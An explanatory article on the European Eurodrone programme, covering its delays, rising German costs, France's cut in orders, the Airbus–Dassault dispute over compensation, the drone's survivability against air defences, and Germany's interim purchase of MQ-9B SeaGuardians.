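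A crew can decide on each missile that its own aircraft fires, but it could hardly examine every target for a swarm of hundreds of small drones attacking at the same time. Software would probably have to select some of the targets, and a project to develop such software for strikes on people could be ineligible for money from the Fund under Article 10(6). The obstacle would be the swarm and its control software, even if the Eurodrone itself remained remotely piloted. In 2021 the government expected the Eurodrone to become part of the Future Combat Air System, a planned network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and told the Bundestag that decisions about autonomy in that network could come as late as 2038.

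## Delays, rising costs and the break with France and Dassault

The four nations first aimed to have the Eurodrone in service in 2025. Spain called the programme "Euromale 2025 RPAS", but BOE's *Real Decreto 1008/2022* (2022), a decree in the country's official gazette, shows that the government had dropped that name by December 2022. As of late 2026, no Eurodrone has flown. The programme is costing Germany far more than planned, France has removed its Eurodrone purchases from its military plans, and Dassault is no longer in the programme and wants compensation from Airbus.

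### Planned and actual dates

Most of the planned dates below come from a German defence ministry report that opposition members quoted in questions the federal government answered in June 2024.

| Milestone | Planned | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review (PDR) | September 2023 | 6 May 2024 |
| Critical design review (CDR) | September 2024, later May 2025 | October 2025 |
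| First flight | January 2027 | 2029 (unconfirmed) |
| Entry into service | 2025 | April 2030 (first German delivery, as planned in 2024) |

The 2025 target could no longer be met when Airbus signed the main contract in February 2022. The contract scheduled the critical design review for September 2024, and the companies could build prototypes only after that. Most of the delay from 2025 to 2030 therefore arose before the contract, while the governments were still deciding what they wanted and what they would pay.

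The new date for the first flight, 2029, is the least certain. It comes from *Eurodrone* (2026), published in November by the Greek magazine Ptisi, and appears only in the magazine's AI-generated summary, which is labelled as possibly inaccurate. In June 2026, Hepher and colleagues still gave 2027. Neither OCCAR nor Airbus appears to have announced the 2029 date.

A long delay is still plausible. Economía Digital's *El Gobierno reprograma el préstamo de 1.429 millones a Airbus* (2026) reported in August that Spain's industry ministry was preparing a decree to postpone its remaining payments to Airbus because of delays. The payments come from a loan meant to finance Spain's part of the programme from 2022 to 2028, according to Ministerio de Industria, Comercio y Turismo's *El Gobierno autoriza conceder dos préstamos a Airbus de 2.137 M€* (2022).

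The 2024 schedule put the first German delivery three years and three months after the first flight. If the aircraft first flies in 2029 and that gap stays the same, Germany will get its first Eurodrone in spring 2032 at the earliest. Germany had planned to have all 21 of its Eurodrones by 2032.

The PDR also came more than eight months after the EU grant's 18-month period was due to end. The Commission may have extended the grant, or the companies may have finished the work with money from the four states. In either case, the delay could not have raised the EU's contribution, because it was capped.

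### Why the reviews were late

The German defence ministry said the PDR was late because some subsystems were not mature enough for the formal review to begin and because Airbus and Dassault were having trouble coordinating their work. The companies said they had solved the underlying problems around the turn of 2024, and the review followed four months later.

The German government classified its answer on what the two companies had disagreed about, saying that disclosure could strain the cooperation and, in particular, relations between France and Germany. When the opposition asked whether the Spanish and Italian companies shared the blame, the government referred to the same classified answer. The dispute may have been about who controlled which part of the work, since a purely technical fault would hardly trouble relations between two governments, but this is a guess.

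The government then moved the CDR back by the same eight months, to May 2025. The companies missed that date too, by five months. OCCAR's *Eurodrone Achieves Major Milestone with Successful Critical Design Review (CDR) Completion* (2025) announced on 15 October that the design phase was over and that prototype production and ground tests could start, but did not explain the further delay.

The CDR was also the first "termination milestone", a point at which the customers could end the contract. The programme passed the milestone with all four states still participating, but France cut its purchases six months later.

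### A fixed price and a bigger bill

The €7.1 billion contract works out to about €118 million for each of the 60 aircraft, including development, ground stations and early support. The price is fixed, so Airbus and its subcontractors should bear the loss if the agreed work takes longer or costs more than expected. Citing the fixed price, the German government told parliament in June 2024 that postponing the critical design review would cost nothing extra.

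In November 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee nevertheless added around €800 million for the Eurodrone, according to hartpunkt's *MALE RPAS* (2026), a report on a German defence news site. Ptisi reports that the committee approved €291.3 million for 2027 that had not been in the government's draft budget. It also raised the commitments the ministry may make for later years by €507.6 million, to €1.16 billion. The total increase of €798.9 million is about eight times the EU's entire grant for the early design.

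The official explanation is that optimising the design created additional needs and that the states' cost-sharing formula was adjusted. 24 Канал's *800 мільйонів євро* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the hartpunkt report, describes the additional needs as extra technical work and approval procedures.

A fixed price covers only the work in the contract, so customers can expect to pay for any changes they request or accept. It sets the total but not each government's share, which can still rise. The German government may have been right in 2024 that the delay by itself would not add to the cost, but its answer was a poor guide to what Germany would end up paying.

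Neither official reason mentions France. Ptisi calls a link between the new formula and the French cut probable, while 24 Канал leaves out the formula and attributes the whole increase to France's exit. The link makes sense arithmetically. Germany has ordered 7 of the 20 systems, or 35 per cent. Without France's four, it would have 7 of 16, or about 44 per cent, and its share of any joint costs would rise accordingly if the states divided them strictly by orders.

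The French exit may still explain less than half of the increase. The magazine Challenges, as quoted by theoderich in *EuroMALE*, a thread on a German-language military forum, reported that the other three states put the cost of continuing without France at more than €700 million. Germany's 44 per cent share of €700 million would be a little over €300 million, which leaves nearly €500 million for the design changes and anything else. This estimate is rough, and if Germany agreed to take on most of the French share, the French exit would account for nearly all of the increase.

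### France stops buying

On 8 April 2026 France's National Assembly published an update to the country's military planning law for 2024 to 2030. *Airbus remains ‘positive' on Eurodrone, despite likely French exit* (Jennings, 2026) reports that, according to the update, France now wanted to take advantage of a new French industry in cheaper drones because the Eurodrone was proving "less suited for high-intensity warfare". High-intensity warfare here means war against an enemy with modern air defences, such as Russia.

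The update cut one Eurodrone system from the fleet planned for 2030 and six from the fleet planned for 2035. France's share of the 2022 contract was four systems, so the earlier plan probably included systems that France had not yet ordered. Overall drone funding rose. Smith (2026), in *France’s LPM 2026 Shift Signals Strategic Drift Away from Eurodrone*, quotes the armed forces ministry as adding €2 billion for drones and loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they attack.

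The update has since become law as *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), which sets a general preference for French industry where possible, with European supply chains as a fallback. A four-nation drone with a German prime contractor fits that preference badly, regardless of any doubts about its military value.

The left-wing party La France insoumise tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, writing that France had invested several hundred million euros in the Eurodrone and that parliament should learn why the programme had failed. The party wanted any savings from the withdrawal to go into other drones.

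Removing the purchases from its national plan did not end France's part in the contract. In June 2026 Hepher and colleagues wrote that France had not formally left. The magazine Challenges had reported that France was negotiating its departure with the other three states, and the ministry would not comment.

Airbus has sounded more confident. Its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said in April that the project was "very likely to move forward with a slightly different setup". Jean-Brice Dumont, the company's head of air power, said at the Berlin air show on 11 June that France remained committed and that the programme still had its original four nations (Jennings, *ILA 2026*, 2026). He added that partners in joint programmes often wait before deciding when to order. This fits the French plan, which does not rule out purchases after 2035, but Airbus also had good reason to reassure the other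 customers.

The reports from November disagree on whether France has left the programme. 24 Канал treats the French exit as a fact, while La Lettre wrote that Dassault was out but the French armed forces were staying. Most likely, France is still formally a member but will not buy a Eurodrone before 2035, if ever. The states have not published the terms of any new arrangement.

### The dispute between Airbus and Dassault

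France's decision hurt Dassault because geographic return roughly ties a country's share of the work to its orders, so a country that buys nothing for ten years has little claim to production work. Spain, for example, is due to get a fifth of the aircraft and has a 23 per cent share in the programme, and its companies could expect at least 19 per cent of the work, according to Aviacionline's *Spain gives green light to Eurodrone program*.

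On 11 June 2026, the day of Dumont's remarks in Berlin, Hepher and colleagues reported that Dassault was seeking compensation from Airbus for part of the investment it stood to lose. Dassault declined to comment, and Airbus referred to Faury's comments in April. The claim is awkward because Dassault lost its work through a decision by the French government. Dassault's case presumably depends on how Airbus, as prime contractor, then redistributed the work, but neither company has set out its legal arguments publicly.

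Relations between the two were already very bad. That same week, Germany and France had given up on their joint fighter jet (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus and Dassault could not agree on who would run its next stage. Two years earlier, the opposition had asked the German government whether the Eurodrone's coordination problems might also delay the fighter, and it answered that it expected no delays.

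A person familiar with the talks told Hepher and colleagues that the disputes over the fighter and the Eurodrone were formally separate but linked "psychologically and politically". Their practical consequences differ because the fighter existed mostly as a plan, while the Eurodrone has a binding contract and a finished design, part of it by Dassault.

The quarrel was public by 1 July, with Singsit reporting the accusation by Dassault's head, Trappier. Press reports from November agree that Dassault has left but differ on how. 24 Канал writes that Dassault itself ended the cooperation, which does not fit Trappier's account in July. La Lettre reports that the claim for compensation has gone to arbitration.

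Someone else now has to take over Dassault's tasks, which included the flight control system. An aircraft cannot fly without one, so the handover could well have contributed to the later first flight and to the extra technical work that Germany is paying for, although none of the reports makes that connection.

### Is the drone still worth having?

French senators were already complaining in 2019 that the Eurodrone was heavy and expensive. The war in Ukraine raised a more serious objection, that the drone would not survive. Trappier told the French Senate in July 2026 that it would probably be "a fairly easy target" wherever the enemy could still fire from the ground or contest the air (Jennings, 2026, *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone*). According to 24 Канал, an aircraft of about 12 tonnes would struggle against modern Russian or Chinese air defences.

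Trappier was hardly neutral. He had praised the project in 2022, when Dassault still had its share of the work, and in 2026 he was fighting Airbus over money. But the French government had reached a similar judgement in April, before the dispute became public, and his argument is also sound. The Eurodrone is large, slow by the standards of military jets, and too expensive to lose often. Losing ten, at €118 million each, would cost more than €1 billion and remove a sixth of the four nations' fleet.

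The French alternative is to buy simpler, cheaper drones and accept losing some, because they are easier to replace. The French air force has shown interest in the Aarok, a lighter drone from the start-up Turgis & Gaillard.

The case for the Eurodrone rests on its use in places where it is not under fire or can keep its distance. Even Trappier granted that its endurance and surveillance would be of some use over a region like the Sahel. It could also watch a border or a stretch of sea from friendly airspace. From 40,000 feet the horizon is almost 400 kilometres away, so a drone with a good radar can see far into a neighbouring country without entering it. Against an enemy with long-range missiles, it would have to stay further back and would see less.

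OCCAR cites the Eurodrone's endurance, high payload and independence from American export rules as advantages. That independence matters whatever kind of war a country expects, and a cheap French drone would provide it for France but not necessarily for Germany, Italy and Spain.

German politicians have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the war in Ukraine to the one drawn in France. In May 2024 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, argued in a motion that 21 Eurodrones by 2032 were too few given the war. The government replied only that its plans followed NATO's capability targets. Germany is also still investing in the large drones it already has. According to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026), the budget committee approved further spending on weapons for the Heron TP in early November 2026, which the defence ministry justified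 on grounds of deterrence and the defence of the alliance.

Both countries may be right about their own needs. France wants drones for a war in which it would lose many of them. Germany also needs long-range surveillance in peacetime and in a crisis, and it has already paid for much of the development. But if the Eurodrone arrives in 2032 instead of 2025, air defences and cheaper competing drones will have had seven more years to improve.

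### American drones in the meantime, and possible new buyers

Germany has not waited for the Eurodrone to meet its need for a maritime patrol drone. In a 2024 reply, the government said that the Eurodrone had potential for this role and would be considered for it in the long term. It also said that it had dropped a planned test campaign with the American MQ-9 SeaGuardian so that it could buy a suitable drone on the market as fast as possible. When the opposition asked how an American purchase would fit with European sovereignty, the government classified its answer.

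Germany then chose the American MQ-9B SeaGuardian. Hoffmann reports in *German Navy to procure MQ-9B SeaGuardian for reconnaissance, ASW* that the German navy is to get eight for about €1.52 billion. Delivery is due between 2028 and 2030, so all eight could arrive before the first Eurodrone. In 2031 and 2032, the navy plans to equip them to hunt submarines. The purchase is more than a stopgap, since a navy would hardly pay for such an upgrade if it meant to retire the drones soon afterwards.

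The purchase weakens the argument from sovereignty, because Germany accepted dependence on the United States when it needed a drone quickly. It also weakens the argument that the Eurodrone is unusually expensive, since the SeaGuardians cost €190 million each, compared with €118 million for the Eurodrone. The comparison is crude because the German order is small and includes naval equipment, spare parts and training for two years of operation, while the Eurodrone figure is from 2022 and leaves out Germany's extra €798.9 million. Adding that whole sum to the contract would raise the average to about €132 million for 60 aircraft, or about €165 million if the total stayed the same and only 48 were built, still below the SeaGuardian figure.

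New customers could make up for some of the lost French orders. Of the two official observers, Japan has shown more concrete interest, since the manufacturer Kawasaki is Airbus's partner in the memorandum on an anti-submarine version. But neither observer has committed to buying anything, and Japan would have to order four systems to replace the French share.
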